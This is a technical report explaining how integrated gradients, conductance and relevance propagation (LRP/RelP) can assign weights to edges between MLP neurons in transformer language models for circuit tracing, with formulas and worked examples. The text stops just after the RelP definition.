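# Integrated gradients and relevance propagation as weights on the edges between neurons in a language model

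## What an edge between two neurons is, and what its weight is for

A language model predicts the next word by passing numbers through a stack of layers containing hundreds of thousands of small computing units, called neurons. Researchers use circuit tracing to try to find out which neurons produced a particular output, and through which other neurons. The result is a graph whose nodes are neurons and whose edges run from earlier neurons to later ones. Each edge has a weight, a number that measures how much the source neuron contributed to the target neuron on the input being studied. Integrated gradients and relevance propagation are two ways of calculating that weight from derivatives.

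In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found some neurons tied to Dallas, some tied to Texas and some that promote the word "Austin". A list of these active neurons doesn't show whether the model used the state to reach the answer. To find out, we need to know how strongly the Dallas neurons drive the Texas neurons, and how strongly the Texas neurons drive the ones that promote "Austin".

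### The parts of the model

Llama and most of its relatives are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector, a long list of numbers, for each token position. Every layer adds something to that vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running sum the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and the layers affect one another only through it. Each layer, or block, has an attention part and an MLP part (for "multilayer perceptron"), so that

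r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i)

where r(i) is the stream after block i, a(i) the output of attention and m(i) the output of the MLP. After the last block a final matrix turns the stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary.

Attention moves information between positions. At position q it computes an attention pattern, a set of weights A_qk over the current and earlier positions k, and outputs the weighted sum Σ_k A_qk v_k, where v_k is a linear function of the stream at position k. The MLP works on one position at a time. A normalisation step comes before each part. In the Llama family this is RMSNorm, which divides the vector by its root-mean-square size.

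The MLP in these models is a gated one. Shazeer introduced the design in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), and PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen are among the model families that took it up, according to *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026). Writing x for the normalised stream at one position, the block computes

h = SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x), and then m = W_down h

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. The function SiLU(z) = z·σ(z) multiplies z by the logistic function σ(z), which climbs from 0 to 1. SiLU is therefore almost flat near zero when z is very negative, and close to z itself when z is large.

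An MLP neuron is one coordinate of h. Its activation is the product of a gate value that passes through SiLU and an "up" value that does not. Neurons are defined on h rather than on the block's output m because SiLU and the product act on each coordinate separately, which distinguishes the coordinates of h from other directions in the same space. The output m is added to the residual stream, which could be rotated, along with every matrix that touches it, without changing the model's behaviour. When Arora and colleagues selected circuits by integrated gradients, those built from coordinates of h were about a hundred times smaller than those built from coordinates of m.

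Each neuron has a separate node at every token position, so a ten-token prompt gives it ten nodes. The neuron's learned weights are the same at every position, but it receives a different vector at each, takes a different value, and passes that value on along different routes. A neuron associated with Texas might be strongly active at "Dallas" and inactive at "capital".

### Why the weight has to be computed

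In a plain feed-forward network, a learned weight connects each neuron to each neuron in the next layer. A transformer stores no such weight between two MLP neurons in different blocks. Instead, the source neuron s adds the vector h_s d_s to the residual stream, where h_s is its activation and d_s is its column of W_down. Every later block receives this vector as part of the stream, so edges can skip layers. The target neuron t takes the dot product of the normalised stream with its row g_t of W_gate and with its row u_t of W_up.

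Multiplying the output weights of one layer by the input weights of another gives what Elhage and colleagues call virtual weights. A pair of neurons at the same position has two of them, g_t·d_s for the gate and u_t·d_s for the up value. Virtual weights are fixed once training ends, so using them alone as edge weights would connect neurons whether or not the source is active. It would also connect nearly every pair, because hardly any dot product will be exactly zero when neurons far outnumber dimensions. A typical MLP layer has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and by Elhage and colleagues' count, the earlier neurons outnumber the dimensions a hundred to one by the middle of a 50-layer model.

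What the source actually supplies to the target's gate, by the direct route, is

h_s (g_t·d_s) / ρ

where ρ is the size by which RMSNorm divides (the norm's own learned scale can be folded into g_t). Both h_s and ρ change with the input. The target's response changes too. Say that the source adds exactly 1 to the target's gate and nothing to its up value. If the gate goes from 2 to 3, SiLU rises from 1.76 to 2.86. The target's activation then rises by 4.4 if its up value is 4, and by 0.11 if its up value is 0.1. If instead the gate goes from −6 to −5, with the up value again at 4, the activation falls by about 0.07. In all three cases the learned weights could be the same.

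When the source is at an earlier token position than the target, its contribution must also pass through attention. Each attention head that carries the contribution multiplies it by the attention pattern entry A_qk, which the model recomputes for every input. The contribution may also reach the target through MLP neurons in between, so the source's direct effect on the target can differ from its total effect.

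*How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* objects to the common description of the residual stream as linear. The stream is a sum of the layers' outputs, but adding a vector to it at one layer does not simply add the same vector, or some simple function of it, at a later one. All the layers after the change respond to it through their normalisation and nonlinear MLPs, and attention brings in information from other positions. The objection is sound, so an edge weight has to be computed for a given input, under some convention for treating the nonlinear steps. Integrated gradients and relevance propagation use different conventions.

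### Circuits and how to test them

A circuit is a sparse subgraph C = (V, E) of the model's full graph, with nodes V and edges E, that accounts for the model's behaviour on some task. Defining "accounts for" requires a metric m that measures the behaviour as a number. Arora and colleagues use subject–verb agreement as their main test. After "The parents", the model should continue with "are", and the metric is the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". They pair this input with a counterfactual, "The parent", whose singular subject requires "is".

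Contribution is always relative to something. The baseline of a neuron is the reference value b with which one compares its activation, either zero or the value it takes on the counterfactual input. Ablation is the corresponding intervention: overwrite the activation of a node v with a reference value, run the rest of the model as usual, and see what happens to the metric,

ablation effect = m(x; do(v ← b)) − m(x)

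where "do(v ← b)" stands for the overwriting. Researchers ablate to zero, to the neuron's mean over a dataset, or to its counterfactual value. Zero is the simplest, though a neuron that is never near zero in normal use may then push the model into states it does not otherwise enter. The baseline for calculating weights and the value for ablation are separate choices. In one set of experiments Arora and colleagues computed attributions against zero and then tested the circuits by mean ablation.

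With ablation in hand, two scores measure a circuit. Write m(M) for the metric of the intact model, m(C) for its value when one ablates everything outside the circuit, m(M∖C) for its value when one ablates the circuit itself, and m(∅) for its value when one ablates all the nodes under consideration, each averaged over the dataset. Then

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

completeness = (m(M∖C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

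A perfect circuit has faithfulness 1 and completeness 0. Lower completeness is better because it measures the share of the behaviour that survives without the circuit. Suppose a model has a logit difference of 4, which drops to 0.5 when every node is ablated. If the circuit alone yields 3.65, its faithfulness is (3.65 − 0.5)/(4 − 0.5) = 0.9. If the model without the circuit yields 0.85, completeness is (0.85 − 0.5)/(4 − 0.5) = 0.1, so the circuit leaves out little of what produces the behaviour.

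Faithfulness and completeness have to be measured separately. If a model has two mechanisms that each suffice for the task, a circuit containing only one of them would score well on faithfulness and badly on completeness. Faithfulness can also exceed 1, because the circuit can outperform the full model if some of the ablated neurons pushed the model away from the right answer. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) describes a closely related pair of criteria as sufficiency (the circuit alone reproduces the behaviour) and necessity (removing the circuit degrades performance).

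In the attribution literature, "completeness" also names a property of the weights, which is that the numbers assigned to all the inputs of a unit add up to the value being explained. Arora and colleagues use the word in both senses, for the ablation score when they evaluate circuits and for the adding-up property when they justify their method. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) calls the adding-up property "conservation". The rest of this report does the same, and uses "completeness" only for the ablation score of a circuit.

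### From patching to gradients

The most direct way to measure what a node contributes is to change it and look. Activation patching runs the model on the input x, replaces the activation of one node n by its value on the counterfactual input x′, and records

effect(n) = m(x; do(n ← n(x′))) − m(x)

Activation patching is ablation with the counterfactual value as the replacement. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists "interchange intervention", "causal tracing" and "resample ablation" as other names for it. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2024) reports many variants in use, with little agreement on the details. Researchers use activation patching as the reference for judging methods that need less compute. It needs a lot of compute because every node requires its own run of the model, and *AtP*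 (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion neuron nodes for a single prompt of 1,024 tokens in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla.

Attribution patching was the answer that became standard around 2023. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed to treat the model as locally linear, so that the effect of a patch is roughly the change in the activation times the gradient of the metric:

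estimate(n) = (n(x′) − n(x)) · ∂m/∂n

One backward pass gives the gradient for every node, so two forward passes and one backward pass cover the whole model. Nanda proposed attribution patching as a way to generate hypotheses for more rigorous tests, and reported that it approximates patching decently for small pieces, such as the output of one attention head, but badly for an entire residual stream. Syed, Rager and Conmy then applied the same approximation to the edges of the graph in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*.

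Papers differ in where they take the gradient. Nanda patches activations from the clean run into the corrupted one and differentiates on the corrupted run, while Kramár and colleagues do the reverse. The two methods would agree up to sign on a linear model. Patching and attribution also differ in sign. Patching measures the effect of replacing the actual value with the baseline, whereas attributions usually take the actual value minus the baseline, so a positive number means that the node's actual value raises the metric.

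For an edge between two neurons, the target's activation h_t takes the place of the metric. The simplest possible edge weight is then

(h_s − b) · ∂h_t/∂h_s

and the case against it needs only one saturated unit. Take a unit whose output equals its input up to 1 and stays at 1 for any larger input. On the actual text the input is 2, and the baseline is 0. The output went from 0 to 1, so the input contributed 1. But the gradient at 2 is zero, because a small nudge there changes nothing, and the formula gives 2 × 0 = 0. Differentiating at the baseline is no better: the gradient there is 1, and the formula gives 2. The truth lies between the two, and neither endpoint reveals it.

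Gated neurons behave much like this on the negative side of SiLU. Suppose a target's gate is −6 on the actual input and 2 on the counterfactual, with the up value fixed at 1. This change in the gate raises the target by 1.78. The gradient at −6 predicts a fall of 0.10, which is wrong in both sign and size, and the gradient at 2 predicts a rise of 8.7.

Kramár and colleagues found the same failure in attention, where the softmax function that sets the pattern can become almost flat when one position takes nearly all the weight. Many of the nodes that attribution patching missed on Pythia-12B were of this kind, and recomputing the attention pattern exactly recovered most of them. They also describe how attribution patching can miss a node whose direct and indirect effects on the output nearly cancel, because a small error in one of them can shrink the estimate to a tiny fraction of the true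 effect.

It is less clear how far the one-unit picture applies to a whole network. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) traced most of the error to nonlinear steps downstream of the patched component. The curvature of the whole network's response was 2 to 66 times that of the component's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting the estimate with the activation function's curvature made it worse, with an error above 750%. The error can also be concentrated in a few components, as in GPT-2, where four components accounted for 80% of the test error (*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, 2026). Both papers measure effects on the model's output, and an edge between two neurons usually spans less of the network, so the size of the error may differ. The mechanism should still apply, because a source neuron's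 activation is measured after its own SiLU, so everything that can saturate on the way to the target is downstream of it.

Both families of methods replace the gradient at a single point with a less local slope. Integrated gradients averages the slope over the whole path from the baseline to the actual value. On the clipped unit, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average is ½ and the contribution is 2 × ½ = 1. Relevance propagation uses the ratio of the unit's output to its input as a constant slope. This ratio is also ½, so the contribution is again 1 when the baseline is zero.

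## Integrated gradients as an edge weight

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced integrated gradients (IG) in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* to measure how much each input to a network, such as a pixel or a word, contributes to a prediction. They did not assign scores to the neurons between input and output. Later papers extended the method to neurons in at least three ways, which can give different numbers for the same pair of neurons. One of these papers prints the formula for one version but names another as the method used.

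### The original method and its axioms

Write F for the network's output, x for the actual input and x′ for the baseline. IG follows the straight line from x′ to x and gives input coordinate i the attribution

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

All the coordinates move together, so at α = 0.3 every pixel has gone 30% of the way from its baseline value to its actual one. In practice a sum over m evenly spaced points stands in for the integral:

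IG_i ≈ (x_i − x′_i) · (1/m) Σ_k ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂x_i, for k = 1 to m

Each point requires one gradient computation. For images, Sundararajan and colleagues used a black image as the baseline. For text, they used all-zero embeddings, which don't correspond to any actual text. They argued that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so zero is a natural limit for unimportant words.

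They argued for the method from axioms because they did not trust the available tests. If someone deletes the pixels with the highest attributions and the score drops, the pixels may have mattered, or the damaged image may simply be unlike anything in the training data. The axioms are these:

- Sensitivity (a): if x and x′ differ in one coordinate only, and F(x) differs from F(x′), that coordinate gets a non-zero attribution.
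- Sensitivity (b): a coordinate on which F does not depend gets zero.
- Implementation invariance: two networks with the same output for every input get the same attributions.
- Linearity: the attributions for aF₁ + bF₂ are a times those for F₁ plus b times those for F₂.
- Conservation: the attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′).
- Symmetry: if swapping two coordinates never changes F, and the two have equal values in x and equal values in x′, they get equal attributions.

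Multiplying the change by the ordinary gradient fails sensitivity (a), as it did for the clipped unit. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes that test but fails implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example in which it assigns different attributions to two networks with identical outputs.

Conservation follows from the chain rule. Along the line, F depends on α alone, and its rate of change is

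dF/dα = Σ_i (x_i − x′_i) ∂F/∂x_i

Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives F(x) − F(x′), and integrating the right side gives the sum of the attributions. This implies sensitivity (a). A coordinate that does not change gets zero attribution because its integral is multiplied by the change in that coordinate. So if only one coordinate changes, its attribution equals the whole difference F(x) − F(x′).

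The 2017 paper also claimed that path methods, which integrate the gradient along some path from x′ to x, are the only ones that satisfy conservation, linearity, sensitivity (b) and implementation invariance together. This claim relied on a 2004 theorem by Friedman about dividing the cost of a project among its users. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) showed in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* that the theorem does not apply directly to networks. Friedman assumed that costs never fall when a user demands more and that no user's share is negative, but a network's output can rise or fall as a coordinate increases. Lundstrom et al. repaired the claim by adding an axiom: if F never falls as the coordinates move from baseline to actual value, no attribution may be negative. For networks with continuous derivatives, the methods that satisfy all the axioms are then exactly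 the averages of path methods over paths on which no coordinate reverses direction.

Methods that average over several paths can give different attributions from IG. For F = min(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), IG attributes the whole change of 1 to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller coordinate all along the straight line from baseline to input. The Shapley–Shubik method, which switches the coordinates on one after another and averages over the possible orders, attributes ½ to each. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that a preference for either answer is somewhat subjective.

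### Blending the inputs: conductance and IG-inputs

A pixel can be set to any value, but a neuron's activation y is computed from the model's input. We can move y from its baseline to its actual value either by interpolating between the baseline and actual inputs and recomputing y at each step, or by setting y directly.

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, blended the inputs. Their measure, conductance, keeps IG's path and uses the chain rule to pick out the part of the gradient that passes through y:

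Cond(y) = Σ_i (x_i − x′_i) ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y)(∂y/∂x_i) dα

This looks expensive, since it involves the derivative of every neuron with respect to every input. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, noticed that the sum over i of (x_i − x′_i) ∂y/∂x_i is just the rate at which y changes as α grows. Hence

Cond(y) = ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y)(dy/dα) dα ≈ Σ_k ∂F(x⁽ᵏ⁾)/∂y · [y(x⁽ᵏ⁾) − y(x⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾)]

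where x⁽ᵏ⁾ = x′ + (k/n)(x − x′) is the k-th of n blended inputs. At each step one multiplies the gradient by the distance y has just moved, and then adds up the products. Nothing in the network stays fixed: attention patterns, normalisation factors and all the other neurons take whatever values the blended input produces. To turn conductance into an edge weight, put the target's activation h_t in place of F and the source's activation h_s in place of y.

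Conductance keeps linearity and sensitivity (b). It also keeps conservation, meaning that the conductances of all the neurons in a layer add up to F(x) − F(x′). The proof assumes that the input's entire effect on the output passes through that layer. This is not true of the neurons in one MLP block of a transformer, because the residual stream also carries the output of earlier blocks past them. The sum therefore needs a separate term for the part that bypasses the neurons.

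A neuron's value can rise and fall again as α grows, and Lundstrom and colleagues point out that conservation no longer implies sensitivity (a) on such a path. Suppose a neuron y rises from 0 to 1 and then returns to 0, and changes elsewhere in the network make ∂F/∂y equal 3 during the rise and 1 during the fall. The conductance of y is 3 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 2, even though y has the same value on both inputs and patching it would change nothing.

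Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, arrived at a similar formula from another direction. They were scoring edges between attention heads and MLP blocks in GPT-2 small, and began with edge attribution patching (EAP), the gradient approximation for edges that Syed, Rager and Conmy had tested. Their method, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over blended inputs. The score of an edge from component u to component v is

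(z′_u − z_u) · (1/m) Σ_k ∂L(e′ + (k/m)(e − e′))/∂z_v

Here z_u and z′_u are the outputs of u on the clean and the corrupted input, e and e′ are the token embeddings of those inputs, L is a loss on the model's output, and the derivative is with respect to the input of v. Saturation was one motive for using blended inputs, and the choice of loss was another. If L is the divergence between the model's output distribution and its own clean distribution, its minimum is at the clean input. The gradient there is zero, so plain EAP gives every edge a score of zero, but the gradient on a blended input is generally not zero.

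An EAP-IG score measures what an edge does to the model's final output. For the contribution of one neuron to another, the corresponding formula, which Arora and colleagues call IG-inputs, is

IGinp(s→t) = [h_s(x) − h_s(x′)] · (1/n) Σ_k ∂h_t(x⁽ᵏ⁾)/∂h_s

Conductance multiplies each gradient by the source's change at that step, whereas IG-inputs averages the gradients and multiplies the average by the source's total change. Arora and colleagues therefore call the path integral in IG-inputs misspecified, but say it should still approximate conductance reasonably well if the source changes by roughly the same amount at each step.

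IG-inputs can give the wrong attribution even in a network with one hidden neuron. Let the input x = α go from 0 to 1, with hidden neuron y = x² and output F = y². F changes by 1, and all of that change should be attributed to the neuron because it is the only route to the output. Conductance gives ∫ 2y · 2α dα = ∫ 4α³ dα = 1, but IG-inputs gives 1 × ∫ 2α² dα = 2/3. IG-inputs is too low because the small gradients from the first half of the path get half the weight in the average, although y covers only a quarter of its range there.

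IG-inputs therefore loses conservation, and with it the guarantee of sensitivity (a), but keeps linearity and sensitivity (b). For the neuron that rises and returns to zero, IG-inputs gives 0, which agrees with patching, while conductance gives 2. IG-inputs is misspecified if the aim is to divide up the change in F along the path, but neither formula is guaranteed to predict the result of a patch.

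The early experiments on image networks point the same way. On 100 ImageNet pictures, Dhamdhere and colleagues compared several measures with the effect of ablating one filter (a group of neurons that share their weights) at a time. The correlation with that effect was 0.79 for conductance, 0.49 for the average gradient alone, and 0.92 for the ordinary gradient times the activation. They discount the last figure because removing one filter at a time is very close to taking a gradient. Conductance did better when they used each measure to select a few filters for a new classifier. With five filters, the accuracy was 69% for conductance and 57% for gradient times activation. Shrikumar and colleagues simultaneously ablated a tenth of the neurons in a layer of a digit classifier, and found that conductance predicted the change no better than the ordinary gradient times the difference from baseline.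 In the second layer they tested, the mean errors were 255.5 and 255.3 respectively. They warn against generalising from this result, but conservation evidently does not by itself improve predictions about ablation.

### Overwriting the activation: IG-activations

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, took the other route. Most of their nodes were features from sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that re-express an activation vector as a combination of a few learned directions, but they applied the same method to neurons for comparison. They leave the input alone and overwrite the activation itself with values between its baseline y′ and its actual value y:

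IGact(y) = (y − y′) ∫₀¹ ∂m(x; do(y ← y′ + α(y − y′)))/∂y dα

where m is the metric. Everything upstream of y keeps its actual value, and everything downstream responds. Marks and colleagues found that attribution patching was already accurate for most of their nodes but underestimated the effect of those in the first MLP and in the early residual stream, and that integration helped considerably there.

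For an edge, put the target's activation in place of the metric. With a zero baseline, the weight becomes

w(s→t) = h_s(x) ∫₀¹ ∂h_t(x; do(h_s ← αh_s(x)))/∂h_s dα

This is the definition that Arora and colleagues print for IG edge weights. It has a simpler form. Write φ(u) for the value of the target when one sets the source to u and runs the rest of the model on x as usual. The derivative under the integral is φ′(αh_s(x)). Substituting u = αh_s(x), so that du = h_s(x) dα, gives

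w(s→t) = ∫ φ′(u) du, from u = 0 to u = h_s(x)

and by the fundamental theorem of calculus this is φ(h_s(x)) − φ(0), or

w(s→t) = h_t(x) − h_t(x; do(h_s ← 0))

The weight is therefore how much the target falls when the source is ablated to zero. With a counterfactual baseline, it equals the effect of activation patching with the sign reversed. The proof requires only that the target change continuously with the source, which it does because every operation in a Llama-style model is smooth.

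In this form, integration approximates an ablation. It uses ten gradient computations to estimate a number that one forward pass with the source set to zero would give exactly. That forward pass also gives the new values of all the later neurons, and therefore the weights of all the edges that leave the source. The weight keeps linearity. It also keeps both forms of sensitivity, because it is non-zero exactly when ablating the source changes the target. It does not keep conservation, because the separate ablation effects of many sources need not add up to the target's value.

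### Moving a whole layer together

Gradients become useful when many sources move at once. Let h be the vector of all the neurons in a layer and b the vector of their baselines. Moving the whole vector along a straight line gives each source the weight

w(s→t) = (h_s − b_s) ∫₀¹ ∂h_t(x; do(h ← b + α(h − b)))/∂h_s dα

This is the 2017 method with the layer as the input and the rest of the network as F, so all the original axioms hold. The weights of all the sources in the layer now add up to h_t(x) − h_t(x; do(h ← b)), the effect of ablating the entire layer. But an individual weight is no longer the effect of ablating that source alone, because we take the gradients with the other sources also part of the way towards their baselines.

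Two simple examples show how much this matters. In both, two sources and their target have the value 1, and the sources' baselines are 0. Either source alone is enough to give the target its value in the first example, but both are needed in the second.

| Target | Weights when each source moves alone | Weights when both move together |
|---|---|---|
| min(1, s₁ + s₂) | 0 and 0 | ½ and ½ |
| max(0, s₁ + s₂ − 1) | 1 and 1 | ½ and ½ |

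For the first target, ablating one source changes nothing, so both edges get a weight of zero and a researcher who prunes by weight would delete everything the target depends on. For the second, the two weights add up to twice the target's value. Moving the sources together gives a total of 1 in both cases, but it assigns the same weights to both mechanisms, while ablation distinguishes a source that has a backup from one that is indispensable.

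Formulas for IG-activations usually show a single node moving, but the reported amounts of computation suggest that whole layers move together. Marks and colleagues state that nodes which do not depend on one another can share the computation, and that the extra computation grows with the number of steps and the depth of the network. If each node needed separate passes, it should also grow with the number of nodes. Arora and colleagues, who built on the same code, report ten backward passes for their node scores, which is too few to move hundreds of thousands of neurons one by one. Their node scores are therefore probably shares of a layer's joint effect and not estimates of separate ablations.

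The papers' descriptions differ more sharply for edges. Marks and colleagues used integrated gradients only for nodes. Their score for an edge from u to d is the product of the gradient of the metric with respect to d, the gradient of d with respect to u, and the change in u. Both gradients are taken at the clean input, with no averaging. For edges that connect the residual stream at one layer to the stream at the next, they also subtract the part that runs through the nodes in between. Arora and colleagues define the edge weight by the single-source formula with a zero baseline, but in their experiment comparing edges they call the method IG-inputs, cite Hanna and colleagues, and report ten steps. The formula describes an ablation effect, whereas IG-inputs averages over blended inputs. If the experiment's label is right, their edge results apply to IG-inputs and don't show how well the exact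 ablation weight would have done.

### Is integration worth it between neurons?

For a single edge, one ablation takes less compute than the series of gradients IG needs. The usual argument for IG despite this is that it takes less compute than ablation when one wants all the connections between two layers. Suppose there are 1,000 sources and 1,000 targets, and the path has ten steps. One backward pass from a target gives the gradients for all the sources, so moving all the sources along the path together takes 10,000 backward passes. Patching each of the million connections separately takes a million forward passes.

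The second figure, though, applies to each connection's effect on the model's final output, which takes a separate intervention for every edge. The edge weights here measure the change in the target's own activation, so 1,000 forward passes are enough, one per source, because each pass shows the change in every target. The reply therefore does not hold for neuron-to-neuron weights, where IG still takes more computation but has the advantage of conservation.

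People disagree about whether conservation is worth having, apparently because they want different things from a weight. Sceptics doubt that the slope near the baseline is useful for understanding the network in its actual state, and would accept attributions that do not sum to a fixed total. Defenders answer that without a fixed total, the attributions are not shares of anything.

The layer-wide weight suits those who want an edge to measure the source's share of the target's value, and the ablation weight suits those who want it to predict what happens when the source is removed.

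Even with conservation, the total depends on the baseline. If a layer's neurons are all set to zero, the rest of the residual stream still affects the target, so the weights add up to less or more than the target's activation. If the baseline is the dataset mean, the target's value when every source is at its mean generally differs from the target's own mean, so the totals do not match from one layer to the next.

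Conservation also doesn't determine which path to use. One argument for the straight line is that the axes of a hidden layer are often arbitrary, and an attribution method should not depend on them. Suppose the activation vector differs from its baseline along one direction only. The straight line gives every direction at right angles to that one zero attribution, which is correct because nothing changed along it. A curved path moves into those directions and comes back, and for any such path one can construct a function that gives them a non-zero attribution. The argument relies on Friedman's theorem to narrow the candidates to path methods, so it needs the extra axiom that Lundstrom and colleagues supplied. It is also weaker for MLP neurons, whose axes are not arbitrary, than for the residual stream.

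Other methods deliberately use a path that isn't a straight line. Lundstrom and colleagues mention two for images, one that steers the path to reduce noise in the gradients and one that gradually removes a blur from the picture. EAP-GP, a 2025 variant of EAP-IG for finding circuits in language models, builds its path step by step from the difference between the gradients on the corrupted and the clean input, to avoid saturated regions.

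A saturated stretch of the path correctly adds nothing to an exact path integral, because the function is not changing there and the gradient is zero. EAP-IG instead averages the gradients and multiplies the average by the source's whole change, so a saturated stretch causes an error by lowering the average. Part of the problem that EAP-GP addresses may therefore come from the averaging. Multiplying each gradient by the source's change over that step, as conductance does, would remove that part without a new path.

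## Relevance propagation as an edge weight

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) takes the value being explained and passes it backward through the network, dividing it at each layer among the units that produced it. Unlike integrated gradients, it does not require a path. Bach, Binder and colleagues introduced LRP in 2015 to measure how much each pixel contributes to the output of an image classifier. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) adapted it to the transformer to measure the association between any two neurons, though the paper's purpose was to rank attention heads. RelP, which combines LRP with attribution patching, is the version now used to compute edge weights between MLP neurons.

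### Dividing a value among its causes

Write R_j for the relevance of unit j, meaning the part of the explained value that LRP assigns to it. Unit j passes a portion R_{i←j} to each of its inputs i, and each input adds up the portions it receives:

R_i = Σ_j R_{i←j}, where Σ_i R_{i←j} = R_j

The second equation imposes conservation on every unit separately, whereas integrated gradients guarantees only that the attributions to the inputs have the right sum.

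Many divisions satisfy this condition, so LRP also needs a rule for choosing one. For a linear unit y_j = Σ_i w_ji a_i, the simplest rule divides relevance in proportion to what each input supplied:

R_{i←j} = (w_ji a_i / y_j) · R_j

If y = 2a₁ − a₂, with a₁ = 3 and a₂ = 2, then y = 4. If the relevance of y is also 4, the 0-rule assigns a relevance of 6 to a₁ and −2 to a₂. The ε-rule adds a small number to the denominator, which reduces noise, and the γ-rule gives extra weight to positive contributions.

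### From relevance to a modified gradient

Nobody has to program these divisions by hand. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, begin with the familiar product of an activation and its gradient, R(x_i) = x_i · ∂f/∂x_i, where f is the network's output. By the chain rule, this product at one layer is related to the product at the next by

R(x_i) = Σ_j (∂y_j/∂x_i) · (x_i / y_j) · R(y_j)

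For a linear layer ∂y_j/∂x_i is just w_ji, and the equation is the 0-rule. So activation times gradient is already a form of LRP.

The same equation shows how to compute other forms. Write each unit's relevance as its activation times a coefficient, R(y_j) = y_j c_j. The activations y_j then cancel, which leaves

c_i = Σ_j J_ji c_j

where J_ji is the local slope of y_j with respect to x_i. This is ordinary backpropagation. To use a different LRP rule at some layer, one changes J_ji at that layer, runs the backward pass as usual, and multiplies the resulting coefficient by the activation. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026), which applies LRP to forecasting models, uses the same formulation, with changes to the slopes at nonlinearities, attention and normalisation.

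The slopes need changing because the ordinary gradient does not conserve relevance in a transformer. Ali and colleagues summed the attributions over the inputs of two small transformers and compared the sums with the models' output scores. For the model that classified images of digits, the sums from activation times gradient were almost anticorrelated with the scores. When they changed the slopes in attention and normalisation, the sums came close to the scores on both models.

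### The four rules for a transformer

Below, const(·) marks a quantity that keeps its value in the forward pass but counts as a constant in the backward pass. In PyTorch, `detach()` does this.

Normalisation causes the worst loss. Leaving aside its learned scale, RMSNorm computes y = x/ρ(x), where ρ(x) is the root-mean-square size of x. Doubling x doubles ρ and leaves y as it was, so the slope along the direction of x is zero, and activation times gradient adds up to zero. In practice a small constant ε under the square root lets a little through. For LayerNorm, an older relative of RMSNorm that also subtracts the mean, Ali and colleagues calculate that the surviving share is 1 − Var(x)/(Var(x) + ε). With a variance of 1 and ε = 10⁻⁶, that is about a millionth. Their remedy is to hold the size constant:

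y_i = x_i / const(ρ)

Each coordinate then keeps all of its relevance. Ali and colleagues proposed this as an ad hoc rule, and *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) later derived it from a Taylor expansion around zero.

In attention, the stream affects the output Σ_k A_qk v_k both through the values v_k and through the pattern A_qk. Ali and colleagues show that activation times gradient gains or loses relevance here. When the attention scores and the vectors that attention averages both have mean zero, the discrepancy is twice their covariance, multiplied by the gradient at the head's output. The covariance will seldom be zero, because the model computes the scores from those same vectors. Their rule holds the pattern constant:

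a_q = Σ_k const(A_qk) v_k

Each position receives relevance in proportion to what it contributed through its value vector. The queries and keys, which the model uses to compute the attention pattern, receive none.

For the activation function, the rule reads SiLU(z) = z·σ(z) as z times a constant:

SiLU(z) → z · const(σ(z))

This is called the "identity rule" because the relevance of the output passes unchanged to z. Using the true derivative would change it. At z = 2, SiLU is 1.76, but z times the derivative is 2.18. At z = −6, SiLU is −0.015, but the product is +0.07, which has the wrong sign. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out that Ali and colleagues had no special rule for this step. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues credit the identity rule to *MambaLRP* (2024), an earlier paper by Rezaei Jafari, Montavon, Müller and Eberle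 on state-space models, which are an alternative to transformers.

That leaves the product of gate and up value in a gated MLP. For p = u·v, the gradient with respect to u is v and the gradient with respect to v is u. Activation times gradient therefore assigns uv to each factor, or 2uv in all. The half rule replaces the product by

p → ½ p + ½ const(p)

which has the same value and half the gradient, so each factor receives ½uv. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues trace this rule to *MambaLRP* and to work by Arras and colleagues (2019) on LSTMs, an older type of network with multiplicative gates. Achtibat and colleagues prove a more general version, in which each of N factors receives 1/N of the product's relevance. This is also the Shapley value with a zero baseline. If one switches the factors on in some order, the product stays at zero until the last one comes on, and each factor comes last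 in 1/N of the possible orders.

### RelP and the weight of an edge

A model with these four changes is a replacement model. Its activations on the input x are identical to the original's, and only its slopes differ.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues define RelP (relevance patching) as attribution patching with the gradient replaced by the LRP coefficient:

RelP(n) = (n(x′) − n(x)) · c_n

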